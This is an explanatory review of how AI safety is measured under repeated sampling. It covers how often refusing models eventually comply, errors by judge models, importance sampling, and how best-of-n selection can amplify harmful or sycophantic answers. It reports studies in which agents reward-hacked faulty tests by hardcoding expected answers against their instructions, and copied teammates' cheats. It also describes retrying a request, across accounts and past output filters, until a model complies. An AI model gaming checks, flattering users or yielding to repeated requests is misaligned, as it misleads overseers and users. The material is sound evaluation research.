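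In general, if p is the chance that an attempt is correct, t the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then

**share of accepted answers that are correct = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)**

The number of attempts does not appear in the formula. With 1,000 attempts, the user would have about 59 candidates instead of six, and 15% of them would still be right. When correct answers are rare, the result depends mainly on how many wrong ones the verifier lets through:

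| Wrong answers accepted | Wrong candidates from 100 attempts | Share of candidates that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.8 | 4% |
| 5% | 4.95 | 15% |
| 1% | 0.99 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 90% |

A second verifier can help a lot. If it checked the same six candidates with the same error rates as the first, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, about 77% of the answers that passed both would be correct. Two copies of the same model would probably make many of the same mistakes, so adding the second copy would help much less.

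The value of 100 attempts therefore depends on what the user can do with the candidates. Pass@100 in this example is 63%. Someone with no way to judge the answers would pick one at random and be right 1% of the time. A user with the original verifier who could try only one candidate would have a 15% chance. If that user could try all six and see which one worked, as a hacker might in an afternoon, the chance would be about 60%.

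## How often a model that refuses once complies on repeated sampling

Tests of dangerous capability often disregard refusals because they are meant to show what a model could do for someone who had removed its safeguards. An ordinary user of the released model still faces refusals, and the simplest response is to ask again. Angell and colleagues measured how often asking again works on five small open models.

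### Ten thousand answers to one request

Angell and colleagues took 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of questions that a safe model should decline, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. They made no attempt to disguise the requests. Each model first gave one answer per request at temperature 0, then 10,000 at temperature 1. A small judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

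| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column is an any-of-n harm rate, so the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B means that 74% of requests drew at least one harmful answer, not that 74% of its answers were harmful. In a smaller test that sampled 100 answers to each of 100 of the requests, the model gave at least one harmful answer to only 11% of requests. A request with a 1% chance of a harmful answer per sample would have had a 63% chance of drawing at least one in that test. Most of the requests behind the 74% must therefore have per-sample rates well below 1%.

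The comparison also changes both the temperature and the number of answers, so a single answer at a temperature of 1 would have been a cleaner baseline.

The ranking of some models changed as the number of answers per request grew. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 answers per request, and to more after that. In the test with 100 answers per request, Llama gave harmful answers to 11% of requests and Qwen to 17%.

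Which of two models looks safer can change with the number of attempts if they spread their risk differently. Suppose model A gives a harmful answer 5% of the time to a fifth of requests, model B does so 0.05% of the time to four fifths of requests, and neither ever does so for the rest. On a single attempt, A's average rate of harmful answers is 1% and B's is 0.04%. After 100 attempts per request, A has given a harmful answer to about 20% of requests and B to 4%. After 10,000, A is still at 20% but B has reached 79%. Testing with many attempts therefore doesn't settle which model is safer, because B is safer for people who ask once and A is safer against someone willing to ask thousands of times.

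### Other tests of repeated requests

Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, sampled four open models on 100 requests from each of four benchmarks. Averaged over the benchmarks, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer was:

| Model | 16 answers | 64 answers | 1,024 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 21.0% | 42.8% | 88.3% |
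| Llama-2-13B | 48.3% | 77.3% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.3% | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 44.5% | 73.5% | 98.8% |

With 16 answers, Qwen2.5-7B looks clearly worse than Llama-2-13B. With 1,024, nobody could tell them apart, as the formula for repeated attempts predicts.

Qwen2.5-7B gave a harmful answer to 99.3% of requests within 1,024 attempts in one study, but to only 63.9% within 10,000 attempts in the other. More attempts cannot lower the share, so the difference must come from the requests, the standard for calling an answer harmful, or both. An any-of-n harm rate from one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the same model's rate on another.

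Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a model's answers to the same request varied over far fewer attempts. He sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and collected 20 answers to each, five at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label.

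Some of these changes were only from a refusal to a heavily qualified answer. The changes were also concentrated in areas where the harm is debatable. For 89% of the requests about copyrighted material, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm had answers that varied that much.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested a commercial model, GPT-4o, and three open models on 90 requests from 18 risk categories. Each model received each request three times in one test and a hundred times in a second, at a temperature of 0. Gemma 3N and GPT-OSS-20B had nearly the same safety score in the first test, 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1, but in the second Gemma failed in 19.5% of its answers and GPT-OSS in 7.8%. Broadwater concludes that small tests can miss large differences between models.

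Sampling more answers cannot explain this result, because at the same temperature an average over three answers per request has the same expected value as an average over a hundred. Converting Gemma's hundred-answer labels to the shorter test's scale gives a score of about 0.88, not 0.978. The two tests probably graded answers differently. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), a shorter account of the same experiments, also reports that heavier sampling changed the ranking of the models, but the same doubt applies to that finding.

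Broadwater also counted gibberish as a failure, along with answers that neither gave harmful help nor explicitly refused. If only harmful answers count, the failure rates fall to 5.4% for Gemma and 1.3% for GPT-OSS.

### Why fifty answers can be plenty or far too few

Broadwater found that his estimates settled after 20 to 50 answers per request. Angell and colleagues, who measured something different, were still finding harmful answers to new requests after thousands, so both findings can be right.

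Suppose a test contains 100 requests. The model gives harmful answers to ten of them half the time, and to each of the other ninety once in a thousand answers. The expected results are:

| Answers per request | Average harm rate | Requests with at least one harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 5% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 5.1% | 67% |
| 10,000 | 5.1% | nearly 100% |

The ninety requests that rarely get a harmful answer add less than 0.1 percentage points to the average. A tester who stopped once the average settled would collect about 50 answers and have a good estimate of how much harmful output to expect from all 100 requests. But that tester would have seen no harmful answer to 86 of them, although someone who kept asking could get one to any of those 86.

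Larsen's advice has the same limit. He recommends one to ten answers per request, depending on the temperature. That is enough to learn how a model usually responds, but far too few to find a response that occurs once in a thousand answers.

### How importance sampling finds rare answers

Drawing 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests means generating and judging 3.13 million answers per model. To reduce this computation, Angell and colleagues propose importance sampling, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of rare events.

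The tester makes an altered copy of the model that refuses much less often and draws answers from the copy. Harmful answers are then common, so a few hundred samples will include many of them. Their frequency says nothing directly about the original model, so the tester gives each harmful answer a weight, which is the probability that the original would write exactly that answer divided by the probability that the copy would. Both are easy to calculate by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The estimate is

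**estimated rate = sum of the weights of the harmful answers / number of answers drawn**

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the copy gives one once in ten. If the copy makes every harmful answer more likely by the same factor, each harmful answer has a weight of 1/1,000. A tester who draws 500 answers from the copy will see about 50 harmful ones, and the estimate is 50 × 1/1,000 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original, the tester would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

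In practice the weights vary, which can make the method fail. If the copy hardly ever writes a kind of harmful answer that the original does, most estimates will leave it out and a few will be far too high. Angell and colleagues therefore kept the copy close to the original, for instance by letting it write only the opening of an answer before the original took over. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the version that gave the steadiest estimates.

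Their estimates generally agreed with those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method also worked for behaviour that users don't ask for. On 20 leading questions for each trait, its estimates of how often two models made up facts or flattered the user were at least as accurate as those from direct sampling at every sample size. The advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer trait.

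The agreement is hardest to check when harmful answers are very rare, which is also when the method would be most useful. If the true rate is one in 10,000, then 10,000 directly sampled answers contain one harmful answer on average and often none. One of the published estimates is about one in 200 billion, which nobody could confirm by direct sampling.

The method also requires access to the model's weights and, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, some initial examples of the rare behaviour. Their own version needs no examples, and they tested it on events as rare as one in a billion. But the models they used had only about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, because checking the accuracy of such estimates takes an enormous number of samples. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*,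 Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of an altered copy, and periodically shift effort towards unfinished answers that look more likely to turn out harmful.

Angell and colleagues also used a method that needed less compute to test 25 paraphrases, written by another model, of each of 309 requests. They found that an innocent change of wording could alter the harm rate by several orders of magnitude. In the test with 100 answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of requests with the original wording and 61% with the riskiest paraphrase. A per-sample rate therefore describes only one exact wording, but someone who asks again will often rephrase the question.

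### When the judge is wrong

The most serious objection to these results is that a judge who reads more answers has more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model refuses a request every time, but the judge wrongly flags some of its refusals as harmful. The chance of at least one false alarm follows the same formula as the chance of at least one harmful answer:

| Harmless answers wrongly flagged | 100 answers | 1,000 answers | 10,000 answers |
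|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | above 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

With a judge that is right 99.9% of the time, a perfectly safe model would appear to give a harmful answer to 63% of requests within 1,000 attempts, but the same judge would add only 0.1 percentage points to the model's average harm rate.

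Even an average becomes unreliable when the behaviour is rarer than the judge's mistakes. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one in 1,000, there will be about ten false alarms for every real case. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), a report on judge models in an educational product, found that false alarms outnumbered real failures even when the false-alarm rate was as low as 1%. Importance sampling does not help, because it estimates how often the judge would flag an answer, rightly or wrongly.

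Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judge models make mistakes, but they report no human check of the answers their judge flagged. Their results do limit how common false alarms could be. For 82% of the requests to Olmo, the judge flagged none of the 10,000 answers. If false alarms were spread evenly across requests, the judge could have wrongly flagged at most about one answer in 50,000. At that rate, false alarms would affect at most 18% of the requests to Llama-3.1-8B, but the judge flagged at least one answer for 74% of them. For mistakes alone to explain that figure, the judge would have to wrongly flag Llama's refusals about seven times as often as Olmo's.

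That is possible because a judge's accuracy varies with the model whose answers it reads. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers that the same StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful, and considered many of them harmless. The researchers then gave four other judge models a balanced mix of the harmful and harmless answers. On average, they did only slightly better than guessing. Most of the answers came from attempts to trick the models, but Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain, repeated requests were among the hardest to judge.

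People read only answers that a judge had already flagged, which are likely to be the confusing ones, so this result does not mean that judges get half of all ordinary refusals wrong. In *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on models that process speech, for example, people checked 500 answers and found that a judge had wrongly flagged 43. In all 43, the model had clearly refused and then added harmless information on the same subject, such as why the request was dangerous.

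One flagged answer is weak evidence that a model complied, but several flagged answers to the same request are much stronger evidence. According to *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), false alarms often distort repeated sampling less than single answers, because most requests that produce one harmful answer produce several. This helps little in the rarest cases, where the result may depend on one flagged answer in 10,000.

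The other studies checked their judges only in limited ways. Larsen compared two judge models, which agreed on 89% of labels. Switching between them changed the share of requests with inconsistent labels from 32% to 27% for one tested model. Broadwater read 100 of his 72,620 judged answers but does not report an error rate. Even if every label he read was correct, the rule of three would only put an upper bound of about 3% on the judge's error rate. That bound is adequate for his average rates but much too loose for estimating how often at least one of 100 answers to a request is harmful.

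### The same answers under four standards

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much a result can depend on the judge. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an older model, 100 times each without changing the wording. They then used several methods to decide whether each request had received at least one harmful answer:

| Method | Requests with at least one harmful answer |
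|---|---|
| Search for common refusal phrases | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Language model with StrongREJECT's criteria | 50% |
| Reading by a researcher | about 42% |

The phrase search counts an answer as harmful if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. It therefore counts incoherent text as harmful, and every set of 100 answers to the same request included at least one without a listed phrase.

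The human reading was informal and relied on one person's judgement. With only 50 requests, chance alone gives the estimate a range of roughly 29% to 56%. Still, the reader largely agreed with the language model about the answers the model had labelled harmful.

Even the lowest figure is a large increase from the 0% that all three automated methods gave when Llama 2-7B answered each request once. So a poor judge can more than double the apparent effect of asking again, but a real effect remains after someone has read the answers. For the same model and a similar set of requests, Hajra and colleagues reported 18% after 64 answers and 73% after 1,024, so about 42% after 100 is a little high but plausible.

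### Checking the flagged answers

One remedy is to measure the judge's mistakes and correct for them. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) combines a small set of answers that people have labelled with a much larger set that only a judge has labelled. If t is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, the corrected rate is

**true rate = (flagged share − f) / (t − f)**

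Correcting the flagged rate for the judge's errors works well for common behaviour. If the judge flags 10% of answers, catches 90% of harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, the true rate is about 9%. For rare behaviour, the tester would have to know the rate of wrong flags extremely precisely. Showing that a judge wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 harmless answers would take about 30,000 answers that a person had confirmed were harmless, with no false alarms.

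Checking an any-of-n harm rate takes much less work if people read only the flagged answers. Angell and colleagues' judge flagged at least one answer for about 230 of the requests to Llama-3.1-8B. If someone read up to five flagged answers for each of these requests, they would read at most about 1,150 of more than three million answers. A request would count toward the rate only if the reader confirmed that at least one answer was harmful. This would remove most false alarms but miss harmful answers that the judge overlooked.

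### Whether the answers were any use

An answer can comply with a harmful request and still be useless. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two models answered the same request for hate speech. An automated judge marked both answers as compliant, but one was essentially harmless and the other was highly toxic.

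The StrongREJECT judge is stricter than a search for refusals because it is instructed to rate how specific, detailed and correct the help is. But it is fine-tuned from a model with only two billion parameters, so its scores are unlikely to show whether technical instructions would work. Angell and colleagues print one answer that just met their threshold. When asked how to make a fake passport, Llama-3.1-8B warned that this was illegal and then began a list of general steps "for educational purposes". Readers would disagree about whether that answer is harmful or just padding.

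Human labels don't necessarily show whether an answer could cause harm either. The people who labelled answers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged whether the model was trying to comply, so they could count instructions as harmful even if following them would fail. Nguyen and colleagues likewise say their scores do not measure an answer's capacity to cause harm.

How much it matters that a model eventually complies depends on the request. A threatening letter or a fake review is harmful as written, and anyone can see whether the model has produced one. For technical procedures that a novice can't check, many more requests could get a non-refusing answer than a usable one.

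### Whether frontier systems behave the same way

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models, and size doesn't reliably predict how a larger model would behave. Olmo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are about the same size, yet one gave harmful answers to 18% of requests and the other to 74%. In Hajra and colleagues' results, Llama-2-13B did worse than the smaller Llama-2-7B. Safety training probably matters more than size, and frontier developers may do much more of it.

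Repeated sampling is also an odd way to misuse an open model, because someone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, which is easier than reading through thousands of refusals. The practical danger is greater with closed models, where a user can't change the weights and can only ask again, but there is the least evidence about them.

GPT-4o, which Broadwater tested, is the only closed model in these tests. It gave at least one harmful answer, but it is now an old model, and he made at most 100 attempts per request. None of these studies reports how often a current frontier model gives at least one harmful answer when a request is repeated thousands of times, with or without the product's safeguards.

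Outsiders can't easily run repeated-sampling tests on closed models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left them out partly because sending harmful requests often led to account suspensions. Suspensions also mean that a misuser could not count on having 10,000 attempts. If a model complies once in 1,000 answers and the company suspends an account after 20 harmful requests, the user has a 2% chance of success before losing the account. Someone with 50 accounts would have a 63% chance.

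If a filter reads the request and blocks it every time, further attempts with the same wording are pointless. If it reads the answer instead, the user gets a new chance with each attempt. Suppose such a filter stops 99% of harmful answers, independently on each attempt. A success rate of one in 1,000 then falls to one in 100,000, and the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts falls from 63% to about 1%. If the filter tends to miss the same kind of answer every time, repeated attempts will find that weakness much sooner.

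Developers could measure all this themselves. They have the weights that importance sampling requires, can send as many harmful requests as they like without risking account suspension, and can run the same requests with the filters on and off.

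## Whether rerankers and verifiers lower or raise harmful output

Suppose that 5% of a model's answers to some request are harmful, and that a product generates 16 answers each time and shows one. How often the user sees a harmful answer depends on what the selector rewards:

| What the selector does | Chance that the user sees a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| Gives scores unrelated to harm | 5% |
| Picks a harmful answer whenever there is one | 56% |
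| Picks a harmless answer whenever there is one | practically zero |

A selector whose scores are unrelated to harm is in effect choosing at random, so the rate stays at 5%. The chance that at least one of the 16 answers is harmful is 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%. A selector that picks a harmless answer whenever there is one fails only if all 16 are harmful, which has a probability of 0.05^16.

These figures assume that the answers are independent, that each has the same 5% chance of being harmful, and that the product always shows one of them. The figures for the two extreme selectors also assume that they detect harm without error.

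A selector can favour harmful answers even if nobody intended it to. For example, a reranker that rewards long, detailed answers will tend to pick an answer that complies over a two-line refusal.

### How much one selection can change a rate

A product can show a harmful answer only if the model has generated one. The chance that at least one of n answers is harmful can't be more than the sum of their individual chances, so

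**rate after selection ≤ n × per-sample rate**

If a model does something once in 10,000 answers, best-of-16 can raise the rate to no more than 0.16%. This limit applies to any behaviour and any selector, including one built to cause harm. The answers don't have to be independent, as long as each has the same per-sample rate. A developer who has shown that a behaviour occurs in fewer than one in a million single answers therefore knows, without testing the selector, that it will occur in fewer than 16 in a million best-of-16 answers. The limit is useless for common behaviour, because at a per-sample rate of 10% it allows any rate up to 100%.

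Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, use an exact formula for how best-of-n changes the probability of a particular answer. Let u be the share of the model's answers to the same request that score lower. If no single answer is very likely, selection multiplies the answer's probability by about n × u^(n − 1):

| Share of answers that score lower | Multiplier, n = 16 | Multiplier, n = 256 |
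|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0005 | practically 0 |
| 90% | 3.3 | practically 0 |
| 99% | 13.8 | 19.7 |
| 99.9% | 15.8 | 198 |

Best-of-n sampling with 16 answers makes any answer that scores in roughly the top 17% more likely, but with 256 answers this holds only for the top 2%. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that best-of-n makes a behaviour more common if the answers that show it have a higher average value of u^(n − 1) than the answers that don't, where u is the fraction of the model's answers that score lower than a given answer. A selector could therefore make a behaviour more common at n = 16 and less common at n = 256 if the answers that show it score well but rarely get the highest scores.

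### Selection at every step and in training

The limit applies to a single choice among complete answers. Some scaffolds instead choose among candidate actions at every step of a task, and the increases can multiply from step to step.

Suppose an agent causes damage only if it takes two unusual actions in a row, each with a 1% chance. Without selection, one run in 10,000 causes damage. If the scaffold samples 16 candidates for each action and its selector always picks the damaging one when it appears, each action has a 15% chance and the chance of both is 2.2%. That is about 220 times the original rate, whereas choosing among 16 complete runs could raise it at most 16-fold. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, suggest that searching step by step may amplify a safety filter's errors more than one final choice does, but they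 did not measure this.

Developers also widely use best-of-n to train models (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*). Suppose a developer trains a model to imitate the winners of best-of-16, then repeats the process with the new model. If the selector always favours a behaviour that starts at one in 10,000 outputs, and the training copies the winners perfectly, the rate rises to 0.16% after one round, 2.5% after two, 34% after three and 99.9% after four.

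Reinforcement learning against a reward model has no n-fold limit. In the idealised version that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(β × reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. β sets how strongly training favours high rewards. If an answer with a probability of one in 10,000 has a reward 10/β higher than every other answer, its probability rises to 69%.

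Training changes the model itself, so a test of single answers can detect a resulting increase in harmful output. The same test would miss the increase if it comes only from how the product selects among several answers.

### Why the highest-scoring answer may be overrated

A reward model's score reflects both the quality of an answer and the model's error, so an answer can rank first because it is excellent or because its score is far too high. As n grows, the top-ranked answer is increasingly likely to be overrated, a problem known as reward over-optimisation.

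Suppose that 1% of the answers to Ana's question about her weekend cite a receipt that doesn't exist, and that the reranker scores these above all others because they look thorough. She would get such an answer 1% of the time from a single attempt, 15% of the time from best-of-16 and 92% of the time from best-of-256. The average score of the selected answers would keep rising, so a developer who looked only at scores would think the product was improving.

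Schweisthal and colleagues observed this pattern with three models on 1,319 mathematics problems, using 512 stored answers to each. As n increased, the selected answers' average score kept rising, but their accuracy peaked and then fell.

Huang and colleagues analyse the problem in terms of coverage, meaning how readily a model produces the answers that an ideal system would give. If the ideal system always gave an answer that the model produces 1% of the time, the coverage coefficient C would be 100. Let ε be the typical (root-mean-square) error in the reward model's scores. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every selection method falls short of the ideal by at least

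**¼ × √C × ε**

With C = 100 and an error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall is 0.25. A small average error can therefore cause a large shortfall when good answers are rare. Best-of-n can do as well as any method under strong assumptions about coverage and with a well-chosen n, but its performance eventually declines as n grows. Huang and colleagues propose a selection method that avoids this decline by limiting how far the selected answers can depart from the model's usual ones.

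Sriraman and Block (2026) argue in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that this analysis measures the wrong things. Developers usually train reward models on which of two answers people preferred, and best-of-n also uses only the ranking of answers, so doubling every score changes the size of the errors but not which answer wins. Sriraman and Block instead measure how often the reward model ranks a pair wrongly, and judge the result by its win rate, the chance that the selected answer is better than an ordinary one (counting a tie as half a win).

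By this standard, they prove that best-of-n is optimal if n is well chosen. Their result is compatible with the earlier one because the assumptions and the goal are different, and they agree that a large n still leads to over-optimisation. Win rate also has a serious weakness as a safety measure because it counts every loss equally. A selector could have an excellent win rate and still return a dangerous answer in one case in a hundred.

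Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, counted how often a reward model approved an unacceptable output that had been selected. A small model completed film reviews, which counted as acceptable if a separate sentiment model rated them positive. The number of unacceptable reviews that were selected and approved rose from 104 with one sample to 210 with 32.

In this experiment, the winner was more likely to get a passing score when there were more samples, whether it deserved one or not. This matters most for a system that treats a passing score as permission to show an answer or carry out an action. The experiment did not test safety, and since the average quality of the winners improved, it also doesn't show that users would have seen more bad reviews.

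Rho and Lee propose raising the pass mark as n grows and letting the system return nothing when no answer passes. If 90% of bad answers score below the pass mark, the best of 32 bad answers has only a 3% chance of failing. Raising that chance to 90% requires a mark that 99.7% of bad answers fall below. With two batches of 16 and stricter marks of this kind, the number of wrongly approved reviews fell from 210 to 63, while the winners' average quality fell only from 0.486 to 0.466 on a scale from −1 to 1.

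### Direct tests with harmful requests

A reranker can cancel much of the benefit of filtering answers for safety before they are ranked. If a model gives harmful answers 5% of the time, and a filter blocks 90% of those and no harmless ones, harmful answers that pass the filter make up 0.5% of everything the model generates. If the product generates 16 answers and the reranker always puts a harmful one first when there is one, users will see a harmful answer 7.7% of the time, compared with 5% if the product showed them a single unfiltered answer.

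Wachi and colleagues tested a safety filter combined with a reranker. They took 714 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and sampled 256 answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B. Llama Guard 3, a safety filter from Meta, removed the answers it classified as unsafe, and a reward model ranked the rest. A separate classifier then labeled the top-ranked answer as harmful or not. The researchers repeated the ranking with a second reward model, using the same answers, filter decisions and harm labels.

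| Method | Harmful winners |
|---|---|
| One answer, after the filter | 9.1% |
| Best of 256, ranked by the Beaver reward model | 13.4% |
| Best of 256, ranked by the Skywork reward model | 6.8% |

(The percentages leave out cases in which the filter blocked every answer.)

With either reward model, filtering left only harmful answers in about 1.6% of cases, so no reranker could have avoided harm there. Beaver ranked a harmful answer first in another 11.7% of cases, and Skywork in another 5.3%, even though at least one harmless answer was available. Since nothing else differed, the choice of reward model explains why selection raised the harm rate in one test and lowered it in the other.

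The experiment used one small model and an automated judge. Using the same labels for both rerankers makes the comparison fairer, but a reranker could still favour the kinds of answers that the judge mislabels. A safe model should decline these requests, so the results suggest that selection can weaken or strengthen a product's refusals. However, the researchers counted harmful answers, not refusals, so a harmless selected answer may have been a refusal or a useless reply.

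The change from 9.1% to 13.4% is also far smaller than the worst case. Beaver apparently had only a moderate tendency to rank harmful answers above harmless ones. Wachi and colleagues simulated a case where harmful answers were rare but their scores varied much more than those of harmless answers. The share of selected answers that were harmful rose from 2.3% with one sample to 99.96% with 8,192. This shows what can happen when a few harmful answers get extreme scores, but the simulation used invented numbers and doesn't predict how any particular product would behave.

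### Direct tests of sycophancy

Ana might tell the chatbot that she thinks she owes €71. Raters may prefer an answer that agrees with her over one that corrects her, and a reward model trained on their ratings can learn the same preference.

Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a language model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average.

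They then ran best-of-n with answers from another model. As n grew, sycophancy became more common on questions where the reward model had favoured agreement and less common on the others. They had grouped the questions using scores for a different model's answers, so the grouping predicted these results and wasn't based on them.

An average across all questions would hide these opposite effects. Older experiments found that selection reduced sycophancy overall, by an amount that depended on the selector. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), researchers told a version of Claude 1.3 to be sycophantic and sampled 4,096 answers to each of a set of common misconceptions. Choosing the best answer with the preference model behind Claude 2 reduced sycophancy. Including a request for truthful answers in the preference model's input reduced it further, and a perfect selector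 that always preferred truthful answers reduced it much more still.

*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) reports that when a reward model called Starling-RM chose the best of n answers, sycophancy fell as n grew. It may have fallen because Starling-RM learned from an AI model's ratings and so did not directly pick up people's taste for agreement. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model, however, seemed to increase sycophancy slightly. A developer therefore can't assume that a reward model will have the same effect when choosing among answers in a product as it had in training.

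None of these experiments tested deliberate deception. A sycophantic model may agree with a mistake because it doesn't know the answer, and a deceptive model may contradict the user. The arithmetic is the same for deception, but real reward models could favour deceptive answers at a quite different rate.

### Selectors that take harm into account

A product can subtract a penalty for harm from each answer's helpfulness score. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use

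**score = helpfulness − λ × harm**

where separate models estimate helpfulness and harm. If λ is 0, the reranker ignores the harm estimate. If λ is very large, it will choose a useless answer over a helpful one that carries a slight risk. Chittepu and colleagues set a limit on average harm and use a small set of practice requests to find the smallest λ that meets it.

For a Llama model with three billion parameters, the chosen value of λ was about 0.6. Ranking by helpfulness alone produced answers that the harm-scoring model rated highly harmful. Raising λ to 2 reduced helpfulness and made the answers only slightly safer.

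A penalty on harm cannot make up for a lack of safe candidates. When Chittepu and colleagues tightened the limit on harm in a best-of-20 test, the penalty weight λ needed to meet it rose from 0.6 to 1.7 and then to 17. At the next limit, no value worked because too few of the model's answers had low enough harm scores.

GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers used as a second judge, gave similar ratings across the values of λ. They argue that it tended to confuse helpfulness with harmlessness. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised models. Their explanation is plausible, but the specialised models might be measuring differences that matter little to people. The method limits only average harm, so it could still allow a rare but severe failure.

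Another approach, soft best-of-n, relies less on the highest score. It picks answers at random but gives higher-scoring ones a better chance. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions. Soft best-of-n helped modestly, but no single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations of safety limits.

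Cautious selection can also make results worse. Wachi and colleagues tested a selector that limits how much it favours high scores. With the Skywork reward model, it gave harmful answers in 8.7% of cases, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-n. Skywork tended to rank harmless answers higher, so relying less on its scores lost some of that benefit. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) similarly argues that the cautious method of Huang and colleagues too rarely selects answers that are unusual but better.

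A developer can also train a model for the kind of selection it will face. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this for best-of-n and for worst-of-n, where someone picks the most harmful of n answers. Their models' win rates under selection were 3% to 8% better than those of models trained by other methods. A tester who drew only single answers from such a model would miss the improvement the training was meant to produce.

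### What accepted and rejected cheats do to other agents

A verifier can also reward misbehaviour if its test is wrong. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. An agent could pass only by cheating, for instance by writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer. The instructions forbade this and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. Exploiting a flaw in the grading to get a passing score is called reward hacking.

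About 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. A product might make 16 independent attempts, each with a 7% chance of cheating, and keep one that passes the tests. If the verifier always selected a cheating attempt when there was one, the product would return a cheat 69% of the time.

Vaid's main experiments measured a different effect, the influence of teammates' submissions on cheating. Agents worked in teams and could read a record of the code their teammates had submitted, with an automatic label showing whether each submission had passed the visible tests. When the record contained a cheat labelled as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

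The n-fold limit cannot be relied on here, because it is based on each candidate's rate of misbehavior, and seeing the cheat raised that rate. A test of agents working alone would therefore greatly underestimate how often the team cheats.

Rejecting a cheat helped less than one might expect. Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels:

- With the cheat marked as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater cut this to 68%.
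- In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the record, nearly all of them marked as rejected, and 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated.

The reviewer was excellent at selecting among the work it judged, but the rejected work still influenced later agents. Vaid suggests that an accepted label may act as permission, and agents often mentioned the acceptance when they explained their reasoning. Vaid also suggests that the record shows agents a method that works, which may be why many copied a cheat even after a reviewer had rejected it. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading.

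The timing of warnings also mattered. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the record showed the cheat without a label, compared with 82% if the cheat was marked as accepted. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it has passed hidden tests, and making sure that warnings reach the team before acceptance.

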